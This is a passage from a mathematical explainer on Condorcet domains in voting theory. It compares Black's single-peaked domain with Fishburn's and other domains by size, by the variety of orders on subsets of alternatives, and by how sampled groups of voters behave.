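The conjecture holds for two and three alternatives but fails for four. Puppe and Slinko's book credits Kim and Roush with finding a domain of nine rankings in 1980, while *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains* (Karpov, Markström and colleagues, 2026) credits the refutation to a 1984 paper by Abello and Charles Johnson. John Craven, unaware of this work, made the same conjecture in 1992. Fishburn responded with a counterexample on five alternatives and later developed his general rule.

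Fishburn proved that his domains, with 9, 20 and 45 rankings, are the largest possible for four, five and six alternatives. Galambos and Reiner later gave an exact formula for their size, which for even n is (n + 3) × 2^(n-3) − (n − 3/2) × C(n-2, n/2-1). With six alternatives, this gives 72 − 27 = 45. The size grows on the order of n × 2^n, so the advantage over Black's domain keeps increasing.

| Alternatives | Black's domain | Fishburn domain | Largest known Condorcet domain |
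|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 32 | 45 | 45 |
| 7 | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 128 | 222 | 224 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,069 | 1,104 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 2,115,186 | 3,155,366 |

The last column gives the true maximum for up to eight alternatives. The figures for ten and 20 alternatives come from a supercomputer search by Karpov and colleagues, and larger domains may exist. The search combined pairs of large domains on n alternatives into domains on n + 1. The two domains in each pair had to agree on the n − 1 alternatives they shared, so only the sets of three containing both unshared alternatives still needed never conditions.

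Fishburn's replacement scheme can also combine large domains into larger ones. It takes a Condorcet domain on n alternatives and replaces one alternative with a group of m new ones, which can appear in any order from a second Condorcet domain. The resulting domain has n + m − 1 alternatives, and its size is the product of the two original sizes. It still prevents cycles. In a set of three with two members of the new group and one outsider, the outsider never ranks between the other two. Every other set of three keeps a never condition from one of the original domains.

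Inserting one Black's domain into another produces a domain only as large as Black's domain on the same number of alternatives. But each time we insert the nine-ranking domain on four alternatives, we add three alternatives and multiply the size by nine. Black's domain grows only eightfold when we add three alternatives. With repeated insertions, the new domain therefore becomes arbitrarily many times larger than Black's domain on the same number of alternatives.

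Karpov and colleagues used their domain on 20 alternatives in the same way. Each step adds 19 alternatives and multiplies the size by 3,155,366, or about 2.198139 per added alternative. In January 2026, this gave the best known lower bound on the maximum size of a Condorcet domain, on the order of 2.198139^n. Raz proved in 2000 that the maximum cannot grow faster than b^n for some constant b, so even the largest Condorcet domains contain a rapidly shrinking share of all n! rankings as n grows.

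Condorcet domains larger than Black's often exclude some alternatives from first place. Slinko showed that a Condorcet domain with more than 2^(n-1) rankings, the size of Black's domain, either is not connected by neighbour swaps or has alternatives that no ranking puts first. The largest domains that Karpov and colleagues found for 19 alternatives are connected, but only five alternatives can come first in them and only five can come last. These domains therefore contain no ranking that suits a voter whose favourite is one of the other 14. In Black's domain on 19 alternatives, all 19 can come first, although only two can come last.

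### Trees and circles

Some alternatives are naturally arranged as a tree, which is a connected network without loops. Suppose a county must choose one of several towns for a library, and the roads between the towns form a tree. A ranking of the towns is single-peaked on the tree if, for every t, its top t towns form a connected part of the tree. If the towns all lie along a single road, this is Black's condition.

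With an odd number of voters, there is always a Condorcet winner. Suppose we start in any town and keep moving to a neighbouring town that beats the current one. Since the roads have no loops, we eventually reach a town m that beats all its neighbours. For any other town y, let x be the first town after m on the way to y. Every voter who prefers m to x also prefers m to y, because their ranking keeps falling from m through x to y. Most voters prefer m to x, so m beats y. This argument comes from Puppe and Slinko, who attribute the study of preferences on trees to Demange in 1982.

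But the tree does not prevent cycles among the alternatives below the winner. Suppose three roads lead from a market town d to villages a, b and c. The rankings dabc, dbca and dcab are all single-peaked on this tree, and they produce Condorcet's cycle among a, b and c below the winner d. Removing an alternative from a line leaves a shorter line, but removing d from this tree leaves three unconnected villages, which voters can rank in any order.

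This tree allows 12 rankings, which is too many for a Condorcet domain on four alternatives. Six have d first, and the other six have a village first and d second, because each village's only road leads to d.

On a circle, there may not even be a Condorcet winner. Suppose an international team is choosing a time for a daily call from options around a 24-hour clock. A ranking is single-peaked on the circle if, for every t, its top t times form an unbroken arc. With three options, any two are adjacent, so all six rankings qualify, including abc, bca and cab. If a, b and c are midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., those last three rankings belong to people who each have a different favourite and would rather move the call eight hours later than eight hours earlier.

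With n alternatives on a circle, there are n possible favourites. For each of the next n − 2 places, a voter can extend the arc of ranked alternatives in either direction, and the remaining alternative comes last. This gives n × 2^(n-2) rankings, or 16 of the 24 for four alternatives. Smaller domains on the circle can still prevent cycles. One example is the Fishburn domain, whose nine rankings all fit the circle a, b, d, c.

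A ranking that is single-peaked on a circle becomes single-peaked on a line if we cut the circle next to the last-place alternative. If the same cut works for all voters, they share an axis and Black's guarantee applies. The team could share a cut if, for example, everyone lived in neighbouring time zones and liked the hours around 3 a.m. least.

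## How many orders of small subsets the domain contains

A domain can contain many rankings that all agree on the order of some pair of alternatives. *Condorcet domains on at most seven alternatives* (Akello-Egwel, Leedham-Green and colleagues, 2025) lists every maximal Condorcet domain in that range, computed on a supercomputer. Some of the domains on seven alternatives contain 93 rankings, compared with 64 in Black's domain, yet all 93 put one particular alternative above another. Voters whose rankings come from such a domain would be unanimous in a choice between those two.

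Karpov, Markström and colleagues (2024), in *Local Diversity of Condorcet Domains*, count suborders instead of rankings. They call a domain (k, s)-abundant if every subset of k alternatives has at least s different suborders. The largest s that satisfies this is the number of suborders on the subset with the fewest, which we can call the domain's minimum for that k.

### Pairs and triples

A domain is ample if it contains both orders of every pair, which makes it (2, 2)-abundant. It is copious if it contains four orders of every triple, the most a Condorcet domain allows, which makes it (3, 4)-abundant.

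Every copious domain is ample. If all rankings in a domain put a above b, then a third alternative c can only go above both, between them or below both, so the domain has at most three suborders on a, b and c.

A high minimum for larger subsets does not guarantee a high minimum for smaller ones. In Fishburn's domain of nine rankings on four alternatives, only dcba puts c above b. Removing it leaves eight rankings, as many as in Black's domain on four alternatives, but all eight put b above c. We therefore have to check the minimum separately for each k.

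Very few rankings can reach the limit on triples. The four rankings abcd, bdac, cadb and dcba have four suborders on every triple. Karpov and colleagues found that four rankings can do this for up to eight alternatives, with 12345678, 43218765, 65872143 and 78563412. Four rankings are not enough for nine or more alternatives. Copiousness is therefore a weak sign of variety, and the differences between domains first appear in subsets of four alternatives.

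### Black's domain has the same count everywhere

Deleting alternatives from Black's domain leaves the complete Black's domain on the shortened axis. Black's domain therefore has 2^(k-1) suborders on each set of k alternatives.

| Alternatives in the subset (k) | Suborders in Black's domain | All possible orders (k!) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | all |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 in 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 24 | 1 in 3 |
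| 5 | 16 | 120 | 2 in 15 |

On the axis a, b, c, d, the triple a, c, d has the suborders acd, cad, cda and dca. The two missing orders, adc and dac, put c last. Any order missing from a larger subset also puts the middle alternative of some triple last, since a ranking that never does so is single-peaked.

Voters can therefore rank any two alternatives in either order, even two extreme budgets or two neighbouring ones. The restriction first appears with triples, and it is the same for every triple, however far apart its members are on the axis.

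Some domains related to Black's have the same count, so abundance cannot distinguish them from it. Karpov and colleagues note that deleting alternatives from a maximal Arrow's single-peaked domain leaves another maximal Arrow's single-peaked domain. All such domains have 2^(k-1) rankings on k alternatives. Deleting alternatives from a group-separable domain leaves a smaller tree of nested groups, which also allows 2^(k-1) rankings on the k alternatives that remain.

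### Domains that do better on short lists

Black's domain reaches the highest possible count on pairs and triples, but not on four alternatives. Raynaud (1982), in *The Individual Freedom Allowed by the Value Restriction Condition*, proved that a Condorcet domain on four alternatives can have at most nine rankings. Each never condition excludes 8 of the 24 rankings, and there are four triples, so the exclusions must overlap a great deal for more than eight rankings to remain. Raynaud drew the 24 rankings as the corners of a polyhedron, with an edge between any two that differ by a swap of neighbours, and worked through the combinations of never conditions. The best combinations exclude 15 rankings, leaving nine, and none of them uses a never-middle condition.

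Of the 1,307,504 ways to choose nine of the 24 rankings, only 24 prevent cycles, and each of these is Fishburn's domain with the alternatives renamed. Raynaud found the structure hard to interpret in terms of voting and suspected that such rare maximum-size domains had little practical interest.

Fishburn's domains keep this lead when n is small. Their minimum number of orders on any five alternatives is 20 when n = 5 and 19 when n = 6, compared with 16 for Black's domain. Karpov and colleagues checked all the maximal Condorcet domains on up to six alternatives and found none with a higher minimum than Fishburn's for any subset size k.

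The lead then disappears, because a Fishburn domain contains a Black's domain. Suppose we keep only alternatives 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 out of seven. The middle number of any three of these is even, so under Fishburn's rule that alternative never comes last. Every suborder on the five is therefore single-peaked, and there can be at most 16 of them.

With five alternatives, the same thing happens on 1, 2, 4 and 5, where the Fishburn domain has only eight suborders. It happens for any n if we keep the first alternative, the last one and all the even-numbered ones. A Fishburn domain's minimum number of suborders on k alternatives therefore equals Black's for every k up to n/2 + 1, with n/2 rounded up.

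### Maximal domains that do worse

The domains of 93 rankings mentioned above have a minimum of one on pairs, the lowest possible, meaning that all the rankings in each domain agree about at least one pair. A domain can be maximal despite such agreement. The smallest example found by Akello-Egwel and colleagues has five alternatives and twelve rankings, all of which put 1 above 5: 12345, 12354, 12534, 13245, 13254, 13524, 14235, 14325, 41235, 41325, 42135 and 43125.

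Suppose we try to add a ranking with 5 above 1. In the existing rankings, 5 never comes first among 2, 3 and 5. Four suborders of this triple already occur, so a fifth would allow a cycle, and the new ranking must put 2 or 3 above 5. Say it is 2. The same reasoning applies to three other triples:

- Since 2 never comes first among 1, 2 and 4, and the new ranking puts 2 above 1, it must put 4 above 2.
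- Since 1 never comes last among 1, 2 and 3, the new ranking must put 3 below 1.
- These requirements leave only 42513, which puts 3 last among 3, 4 and 5. In the existing rankings, 3 never comes last there.

If we start with 3 above 5 instead, the same steps lead to 43512, which fails in the same way because it puts 2 last among 2, 4 and 5. So allowing voters to disagree about other alternatives can force them to agree about 1 and 5.

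Such domains account for 3 of the 1,362 maximal domains on five alternatives, counting a domain and its reversal separately, and about 1 per cent of the 256,895 on six. The largest of them on six alternatives has 40 rankings, compared with a maximum of 45 for any Condorcet domain. Only very large domains seem to be exempt from this. Karpov and colleagues reported in 2026 that every maximal domain on seven alternatives with at least 94 rankings matches or exceeds Black's minimum on subsets of four and of five alternatives.

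Small maximal domains fall below Black's in a simpler way. Those with only four rankings can't have more than four suborders on any subset.

### Why no domain keeps its lead on a long list

For any fixed k, every Condorcet domain with enough alternatives, including Fishburn's domains, has at most 2^(k-1) suborders on at least one subset of k alternatives. Karpov and colleagues proved this with Ramsey's theorem, a 1930 result showing that sufficiently large structures must contain certain patterns.

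We number the alternatives in the order of one of the domain's rankings, so that the domain contains 12…n. By Sen's theorem, every triple satisfies at least one of the nine never conditions. The ranking 12…n rules out three of these, because it puts the lowest number of each triple first, the middle number second and the highest number last. We give each of the remaining six a colour, and colour every triple by a condition it satisfies, choosing any one if there are several.

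Ramsey's theorem guarantees that, with a fixed number of colours and enough alternatives, there are k alternatives whose triples all have the same colour. A single rule, such as "the middle-numbered alternative never comes last", then applies to every triple of those k alternatives.

A single rule of this kind allows at most 2^(k-1) suborders, whichever of the six it is:

- If the rule bars a place in the numbering from coming last, there are at most two choices for the last alternative at each step, as in Arrow's single-peaked domains.
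- If the rule bars a place from coming first, the same argument works from the top down.
- If the lowest-numbered one of three never comes second, then the lowest-numbered of all k must rank above all the others or below all the others, since otherwise it would come between two of them. We then remove it and repeat. If the rule concerns the highest-numbered one, we start from the other end.

Each of the k − 1 steps allows at most two choices, which gives the limit of 2^(k − 1). Raynaud (1981), in *Paradoxical Results from Inada's Conditions for Majority Rule*, had proved more generally that the limit holds whenever the triples all have never-last conditions, all have never-first conditions, or all have never-middle conditions, even if the alternatives named in them follow no pattern.

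Raynaud saw this as a result about freedom, which he measured by the number of different opinions a person may hold. It seemed paradoxical to him that conditions on triples alone, which look much looser than a common axis, allow no more opinions. Domains such as Fishburn's exceed his limit by mixing never-first and never-last conditions. Ramsey's theorem implies that a long enough list of alternatives contains a subset of any given size whose triples all satisfy the same kind of condition, however the conditions are mixed.

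Black's domain has exactly 2^(k-1) suborders on every subset of k alternatives, and no Condorcet domain on a large set of alternatives has a higher minimum across subsets of that size. This holds even though some Condorcet domains contain many more rankings overall, with the largest known one on 20 alternatives having about six times as many as Black's.

The limit comes from excluding cycles, not from having too few rankings. *Small families of partially shattering permutations* (Girão, Michel and Tamitegama, 2024) studies the same counts for arbitrary sets of rankings. It cites a result by Spencer that, if cycles are allowed, a number of rankings proportional to log n is enough to include all k! orders on every subset of k alternatives. Even a Condorcet domain with millions of rankings can't include nine of the 24 orders on every subset of four.

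The number 2^(k-1) also appears in Girão and colleagues' own work, for a different reason. They show that if the number of rankings is fixed and the list of alternatives is long enough, some k alternatives have at most 2^(k-1) suborders, whether or not the rankings allow cycles. They first find two large groups of alternatives, A and B, such that every ranking puts all of A above all of B or all of B above all of A. They then split A in the same way, and so on. If we pick one alternative from each B, every ranking puts each of them above all the later ones or below all the later ones, so there are again two choices at each step. For ten rankings and k = 4, the argument needs about 18 trillion alternatives, so it does not apply to real committees.

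### How long the list has to be

Ramsey's theorem is also a poor guide to when the limit takes effect. Even with two colours instead of six, 13 alternatives are needed to guarantee four whose triples all have the same colour, and this is the only such number known exactly. In practice the lead disappears much sooner, because a subset can have as few as 2^(k-1) suborders without all its triples obeying the same rule. The table combines the computer results of Karpov and colleagues.

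| Alternatives in the domain (n) | Highest minimum on 4 | Highest minimum on 5 | Fishburn's minimum on 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | – | – |
| 5 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 8 | 19 | 19 |
| 7 | 8 | 18 | 16 |
| 8 | 8 | 18 | 16 |
| 9 or more | 8 | 16 | 16 |

The minimum number of orders that Black's domain contains is 8 over subsets of four alternatives and 16 over subsets of five. With n alternatives in total, no Condorcet domain has a higher minimum for subsets of four when n ≥ 5, or for subsets of five when n ≥ 9.

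For subsets of four, we can prove this without a computer. Suppose a Condorcet domain on five alternatives had nine suborders on every subset of four. Each subset would then follow Fishburn's pattern, since no other Condorcet domain on four alternatives has nine rankings. In that pattern, two of the four triples have never-last conditions, both on the same alternative, and the other two have never-first conditions. The five subsets would therefore contain ten never-last triples in total. Each triple belongs to two subsets, so only five of the ten would be distinct.

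Let x be the alternative that one of the five triples names. This triple belongs to two sets of four, and each set must contain another never-last triple that names x. These two further triples are different, because no two triples lie together in more than one set of four. At least three never-last triples therefore name x. Any other named alternative would also need at least three, but there are only five in all. So all five name x, and x belongs to every set of four. But one of the sets leaves x out, so no such domain exists.

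The table also shows that the largest domain need not have the highest minimum. With seven alternatives, Fishburn's domain is the largest possible, with 100 rankings, but it has only 16 suborders on some sets of five alternatives. A domain with 96 rankings has at least 18 on every set of five. With eight alternatives, the largest domain has 224 rankings and a minimum of 40 suborders on sets of six, while two domains with 219 rankings have a minimum of 41.

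The exact threshold for subsets of six is still open. Black's domain has a minimum of 32 orders on these subsets. The two domains with 219 rankings still have a higher minimum at n = 8, although the minimum for Fishburn's domain has dropped to 32 by n = 9.

Black's domain shares first place with many others, including Arrow's single-peaked and group-separable domains and the set-alternating domains, which some of the same researchers introduced in 2023. Set-alternating domains have at least 2^(k-1) suborders on every subset of k alternatives, and the largest contain on the order of 2.1973^n rankings, compared with 2^(n-1) in Black's. A theorist who wanted only a high minimum and many rankings would choose one of these largest domains over Black's.

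### The minimum and the sum

The minimum depends only on the subset with the fewest suborders. Hashemi and Endriss, in *Measuring Diversity of Preferences in a Group* (2014), proposed an index that includes every subset of a given size k. It adds up the number of different suborders on each subset and subtracts one per subset, so a group in which everyone agrees scores zero. Karpov and colleagues compare this index to utilitarianism, because high variety on one subset can make up for low variety on another. They call their own measure egalitarian, although it treats subsets of alternatives equally, not voters.

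In Black's domain, all subsets of the same size have the same number of suborders, so a domain with the same minimum but more suborders on some subset has a larger sum. One example is the Fishburn domain on five alternatives, whose 20 rankings are 12345, 12435, 12453, 21345, 21435, 21453, 24135, 24153, 24513, 24531, 42135, 42153, 42513, 42531, 45213, 45231, 45321, 54213, 54231 and 54321. The table gives the number of suborders on each set of four alternatives.

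| Alternatives kept | Fishburn domain | Black's domain |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 | 8 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Total | 44 | 40 |

Both domains have a minimum of eight suborders per subset, but Fishburn's has four more in total. Subtracting one for each of the five subsets gives an index of 39 for Fishburn's domain and 35 for Black's.

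The two measures can also rank domains differently. If we remove 24513 and 24531 from the Fishburn domain, the set 1, 2, 4, 5 loses the suborder 2451 and has only seven left. The set 1, 2, 3, 4 drops to eight, and the other three sets still have nine each. The sum is 42, still above Black's 40, but the minimum is now below Black's. Which domain offers more variety depends on whether we care about a typical short list or the worst one. A council that can't predict which proposals will reach the final vote has some reason to consider the worst case.

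Black's domain still falls short of the largest possible sum when there are five or more alternatives. We can put four alternatives in one bloc, ranked in Fishburn's nine ways, and the rest in another, ranked by single-peaked orders, and let voters rank either bloc first. This prevents cycles because, in any triple split between the blocs, the alternative alone in its bloc is never ranked between the other two. The new domain has nine suborders on the first bloc and eight on every other set of four, so its sum over all sets of four is one higher than Black's.

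On sets of four alternatives, however, no Condorcet domain can average many more suborders than Black's. With five or more alternatives, any five include a set of four with at most eight suborders, and the other four sets of four have at most nine each, so the average over the five sets is at most 44/5, or 8.8. Each set of four belongs to the same number of sets of five, so the average over all sets of four is also at most 8.8. Black's domain averages 8, about 9 per cent less.

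Compared with other Condorcet domains, the complete domain is therefore diverse on small subsets of a long list. The smallest number of orders it allows on any subset of a given size is as high as a Condorcet domain can have, and on sets of four its average is close to the highest possible. It is low in diversity compared with the set of all rankings, since it allows only a third of the orders on any four alternatives and 2 in 15 on any five. It also has fewer complete rankings than many other Condorcet domains, and its sum is the smallest possible for a domain with its minimum. These counts cover the orders the domain allows, and a small group of voters may hold only some of them.

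## Why small groups of single-peaked voters show few orders

Karpov and colleagues also measured abundance in random groups of 50 voters. For each group, they counted the different orders in which voters ranked each subset of a given size, and took the smallest count. For subsets of three and four alternatives, groups drawn from Black's domain had the lowest counts of the domains compared, even though no Condorcet domain on many alternatives has a higher minimum than Black's full domain.

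### The sampling experiment

Each sample had 50 voters and seven alternatives, and Karpov and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from each of six sources:

- Black's domain on one given axis, with 64 rankings
- the Fishburn domain, with 100
- a group-separable domain, with 64
- the domain of 96 rankings that has at least 18 orders on every set of five alternatives
- all 5,040 possible rankings
- the rankings that university students gave to their courses

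For subsets of three and four, the samples from all 5,040 rankings had the highest average abundance. The students' rankings also had higher abundance than the Condorcet domains. Among the Condorcet domains, the group-separable one had the highest abundance for every subset size except six, where the domain of 96 rankings had more.

### Two rankings out of 64

The left end of the axis 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 shows why Black's domain does so badly. The domain allows four orders of the triple 1, 2, 3, but two of them, 123 and 213, each come from only one ranking. Both orders put 1 above 3, which is impossible for a voter whose favourite is 3 or anything further right. A voter whose favourite is 1 must have the ranking 1234567, and a voter whose favourite is 2 and who prefers 1 to 3 must have the ranking 2134567.

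| Order of 1, 2, 3 | Rankings that contain it | Chance that 50 voters all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 123 | 1 of 64 | 46% |
| 213 | 1 of 64 | 46% |
| 231 | 5 of 64 | 2% |
| 321 | 57 of 64 | almost zero |

Each voter has a 63 in 64 chance of not holding 1234567, so the chance that none of the 50 holds it is (63/64)^50, or about 0.455. The same is true of 2134567. The chance that no voter holds either order is (62/64)^50, or about 0.204. The chance that a sample lacks at least one of them is therefore 0.455 + 0.455 − 0.204, or about 71 per cent, and in that case the triple shows at most three orders.

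The other end of the axis has the same problem, because only 7654321 and 6754321 put 7 above 5. Abundance depends on the triple with the fewest orders, so a sample must contain all four rankings, two from each end, to show four orders on every triple. Only about 8 per cent of samples do. About 37 per cent miss both rankings at one or both ends, which leaves a triple with at most two orders.

The same happens with larger subsets. For alternatives 1, 2, 3 and 4, four of the eight possible orders come from only one ranking each: 1234567, 2134567, 2314567 and 3214567. A sample of 50 voters shows about six of the eight orders on average. If voters can hold any ranking, a sample of the same size shows about 21 of the 24 orders of a given set of four.

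These rankings are rare because most rankings in the domain put an alternative near the middle first. Of the 64 rankings, 50 have 3, 4 or 5 on top, and only one has 1. A sample of 50 voters includes, on average, less than one voter whose favourite is 1. Voters drawn this way can disagree about which middle alternative is best, but nearly all of them prefer 3 to 1.

Fishburn's domain also has uncommon orders, but they are less rare than those in the single-peaked domain. In the version where even-numbered middle alternatives never come last, only 6 of the 100 rankings put alternative 3 above alternative 2. A sample of 50 contains none of these six about 5 per cent of the time.

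The paper gives the number of alternatives as seven for all the samples, but as five in the sentence about Black's domain. With five alternatives, each of the four rare rankings would be one of 16, and roughly 85 per cent of samples would show four orders on every triple. Seven is more likely to be right because it matches the rest of the set-up and easily explains the low counts.

### Equal shares and the entropy index

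The group-separable domain in the experiment comes from a caterpillar tree, in which each split separates one alternative from the rest. A voter puts the first alternative at the top or bottom of the ranking, the second at the top or bottom of the remaining places, and so on. If every ranking in the domain is equally likely, each choice is independent and equally likely to be top or bottom.

For any three alternatives, one coin toss decides whether the first to split off goes above or below the other two, and another decides the order of those two. Each of the four possible orders therefore has probability 1/4. The chance that none of 50 voters has a given order is (3/4)^50, or about 1 in 1.8 million. Even across 35 triples, the chance that a sample lacks one or more of the four orders on at least one triple is below 1 in 12,000.

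The domain also does well on subsets of four, where its eight orders are equally common. On a given subset, a sample of 50 voters has about a 1 per cent chance of missing at least one of them. On subsets of six, the domain has 32 equally common orders, and 50 voters are too few to show them all. A sample shows about 25 on average. A domain with more rankings then has an advantage, which probably explains why the domain with 96 rankings overtook this one.

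Abundance counts an order the same whether one voter holds it or twenty do. Hashemi and Endriss had already found that such counts are coarse. They drew a million profiles of 50 voters and five alternatives, with all rankings equally likely. Their index took only one value when they counted orders of pairs, and only four when they counted orders of triples.

For profiles with the same abundance, Karpov and colleagues therefore propose an index based on entropy, which measures how evenly voters are spread over the orders. If the orders of a subset have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is the sum of −p ln p over these shares. It is zero when everyone agrees and ln s when s orders are equally common. The index is the lowest entropy on any subset of size k.

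With one voter for each ranking in the domain, the entropies for a triple are:

- **Group-separable domain:** ln 4, or about 1.39, on every triple.
- **Black's domain:** about 0.43 on 1, 2, 3, where the shares are 1/64, 1/64, 5/64 and 57/64. This is what about one and a half equally common orders would give.

Karpov and colleagues note that maximal group-separable domains have the highest entropy, because all 2^(k-1) orders of any k alternatives have equal shares.

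They also suggest reading entropy as a rough guide to how many voters would have to change their rankings before an order disappeared. In a group-separable sample, an average of 12 or 13 of the 50 voters hold each order of a triple. When a sample from Black's domain contains the order 123, there is about a two-thirds chance that only one voter holds it, in which case the order would disappear if that voter did not vote.

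### What happens with more voters

Small samples from Black's domain can miss some orders, but this shortage disappears as samples grow, because every ranking in the domain eventually appears. The table gives the chance that a random sample from the domain on seven alternatives contains all four orders of 1, 2 and 3 that the domain allows.

| Voters | Chance of all four orders |
|---|---|
| 50 | 29% |
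| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 400 | 99.6% |

Karpov and colleagues cite the coupon collector problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect every item in a set, as a guide to how many voters are enough. They say that if a domain has at least s orders on every subset of size k, a random sample will typically have them too once the number of voters is well above s log s. For triples, s is 4 and the formula gives about 5.5 voters. This estimate works for group-separable domains, where the orders are equally common, but it is far too low for Black's domain, where 50 voters usually fall short. Applying the formula to the 64 complete rankings in Black's domain, which are equally common, gives a safer estimate of about 266 voters.

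Lengthening the axis makes the problem worse. Each extra alternative doubles the number of rankings in Black's domain, but still only two of them put 1 above 3. With ten alternatives, the domain has 512 rankings, and a sample of 50 misses at least one of those two 99 per cent of the time. In a group-separable domain, each order of a triple that occurs appears in a quarter of the rankings, however many alternatives there are.

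Restricting preferences to an axis therefore greatly increases the number of voters needed to show a variety of orders on every triple. Karpov and colleagues report that with eight alternatives and no restriction, 14 random rankings are enough for an expected minimum of four orders on every triple. In Black's domain on eight alternatives, about 235 voters are needed for even a 50 per cent chance of including all four rare rankings at the ends.

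### Choosing the favourite first

The calculations so far assume that every ranking in the domain is equally likely. In *Generating Single Peaked Votes*, Walsh (2015) gives a simple way to draw rankings with equal probability, building each one from the bottom up and tossing a coin at every step. He wrote the note to correct the common mistake of using methods that made some rankings more likely than others.

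One of these methods, from the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, first picks the favourite, with every alternative equally likely, and then works outwards. At each step, it ranks the nearest unranked alternative on either the left or the right, with equal chances until one side runs out.

With three alternatives, two of the four single-peaked rankings have the middle alternative on top. Walsh points out that uniform sampling produces one of these two half the time, while Conitzer's method does so a third of the time. The gap widens quickly as the axis gets longer. According to *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (2023), with eight alternatives Conitzer's method gives the axis or its reverse 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.5 per cent under uniform sampling.

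Drawing the favourites first changes the result for the triple 1, 2, 3. With seven alternatives, a voter has a 1 in 7 chance of favouring 1, and anyone who does must hold the order 1234567. A voter who favours 2 is equally likely to rank 1 or 3 next, so 213 and 231 each have a share of 1 in 14. The remaining 5 in 7 voters hold 321. A sample of 50 misses at least one of these four orders only about 5 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent under uniform sampling. The domain and the number of voters are the same in both cases, so Black's domain might not have come last in the experiment if Karpov and colleagues had drawn the favourites first.

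*Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) finds that samples from Conitzer's method are almost indistinguishable from samples generated by placing voters and candidates at random on a line. Uniform samples cluster around rankings that start in the middle of the axis and move outwards on both sides. Conitzer's method is therefore a better model of a population spread evenly along a spectrum, while uniform sampling suits one in which few people favour the extremes.

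Some evidence supports the second picture. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examined real elections that were single-peaked, or became so once a few candidates or voters were removed. The pattern of first choices along the axis suggested that uniform sampling might be more realistic. But the single-peaked elections in this collection were degenerate cases, so they are weak evidence about ordinary electorates. *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (2024) recommends running experiments with both methods, because they tend to produce qualitatively different elections.

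### Students' course choices

The real rankings in the experiment come from surveys at AGH University of Science and Technology in Kraków. According to PrefLib, which hosts the data, each student ranked all the available courses, nine in 2003 and seven in 2004.

Karpov and colleagues first measured the abundance of each year's complete data. In both years, all the students ranked at least one pair of courses in the same order because of a single course that every student takes. After removing that course and keeping only the five most popular courses, they found much more variety.

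| Courses in the subset | Fewest orders, 2003 | Fewest orders, 2004 | Black's domain | All possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 16 | 120 |

A Condorcet domain has at most four orders on any triple, so these students' rankings do not belong to one. In both years, then, for any three of the five courses, we could pick three students whose majority preferences cycle. The majority preferences of all the students may not have cycled, since that depends on how many students held each order.

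Hashemi and Endriss used the 2004 data in their earlier experiment, where they drew groups of 50 students and kept five courses. These groups were usually less diverse than groups with completely random rankings, on all four indices they plotted. So the students' tastes had some common structure, but not enough to rule out cycles.

Some details of the data remain unclear. Karpov and colleagues give 123 students for 2003 and 70 for 2004, and remark that the smaller group had the higher abundance. But Hashemi and Endriss count 153 students in 2004, as does *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025). The 70 may be the number of different rankings. If so, the counts of orders are still correct, but the comparison of group sizes is not. For the random samples, Karpov and colleagues say they removed alternatives 8 and 9 from the 2004 data, but that data had only seven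 courses, so either they removed nothing or the samples came from the 2003 survey.

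## Other ways to measure the variety of opinion

Karpov and colleagues' measure of abundance counts an order of three or four alternatives fully even if only one ranking in the domain contains it. Black's domain scores lower on measures that compare complete rankings, and its results are mixed on measures that count the ranks each alternative can take.

### Distance from a random ranking

Outer diversity, which Faliszewski and colleagues introduced in February 2026, measures how much voters would have to change their rankings if they could hold any ranking but had to submit one from the domain. For each of the n! rankings, we find the swap distance to the nearest ranking in the domain, which is the number of pairs of alternatives that the two rankings put in opposite order. We then average these distances and divide by n(n-1)/2, the largest distance possible. If the result is A, outer diversity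 is 1 − 2A.

A domain with one ranking scores 0, because a random ranking disagrees with it on half of all pairs on average. The set of all rankings scores 1.

With three alternatives on the axis a, b, c, Black's domain contains abc, bac, bca and cba. The other two rankings, acb and cab, are each one swap from the domain, since acb becomes abc and cab becomes cba. Averaged over all six rankings, the distance to the domain is 1/3 of a swap. Dividing by 3, the largest possible distance, gives A = 1/9, so outer diversity is 7/9, or about 0.78. Every other cycle-free domain with four rankings of three alternatives has the same score, because its two missing rankings are also one swap away.

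Differences appear with four alternatives. Of the 24 rankings, 8 are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, d, 8 are one swap away, 6 are two swaps away and 2 are three swaps away. The two furthest, adcb and dabc, both rank the two ends of the axis first and second. The distances add up to 26 swaps, which gives a score of 0.639.

For the group-separable domain with two blocs of two parties, the distances add up to 24 swaps and the score is 0.667. For the caterpillar domain, in which each split separates one alternative from the rest, they add up to 20 and the score is 0.722. Both domains have eight rankings, as does the single-peaked domain. Fishburn's domain has nine, but its distances also add up to 24, so it scores the same as the two-bloc domain.

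### Domains of the same size

Faliszewski and colleagues calculated the scores for eight alternatives, where two rankings can differ by up to 28 swaps. In the balanced group-separable domain, each split divides a group in half.

| Domain | Rankings | Average swaps to the nearest ranking | Outer diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar group-separable | 128 | 5.4 | 0.613 |
| Balanced group-separable | 128 | 7.2 | 0.486 |
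| Largest Condorcet domain | 224 | 7.9 | 0.435 |
| Black's | 128 | 8.0 | 0.432 |
| Single-crossing (average of a sample) | 29 | 8.8 | about 0.37 |
| One ranking and its reverse | 2 | 10.8 | 0.232 |

Black's domain and the two group-separable domains each have 128 rankings, so size does not explain the gap between Black's score and the other two. The largest Condorcet domain has 96 more rankings than Black's but scores almost the same, and only four of the eight alternatives come first in any of its rankings. In the last row, the axis and its reverse alone score 0.232, so the other 126 rankings in Black's domain add only 0.200.

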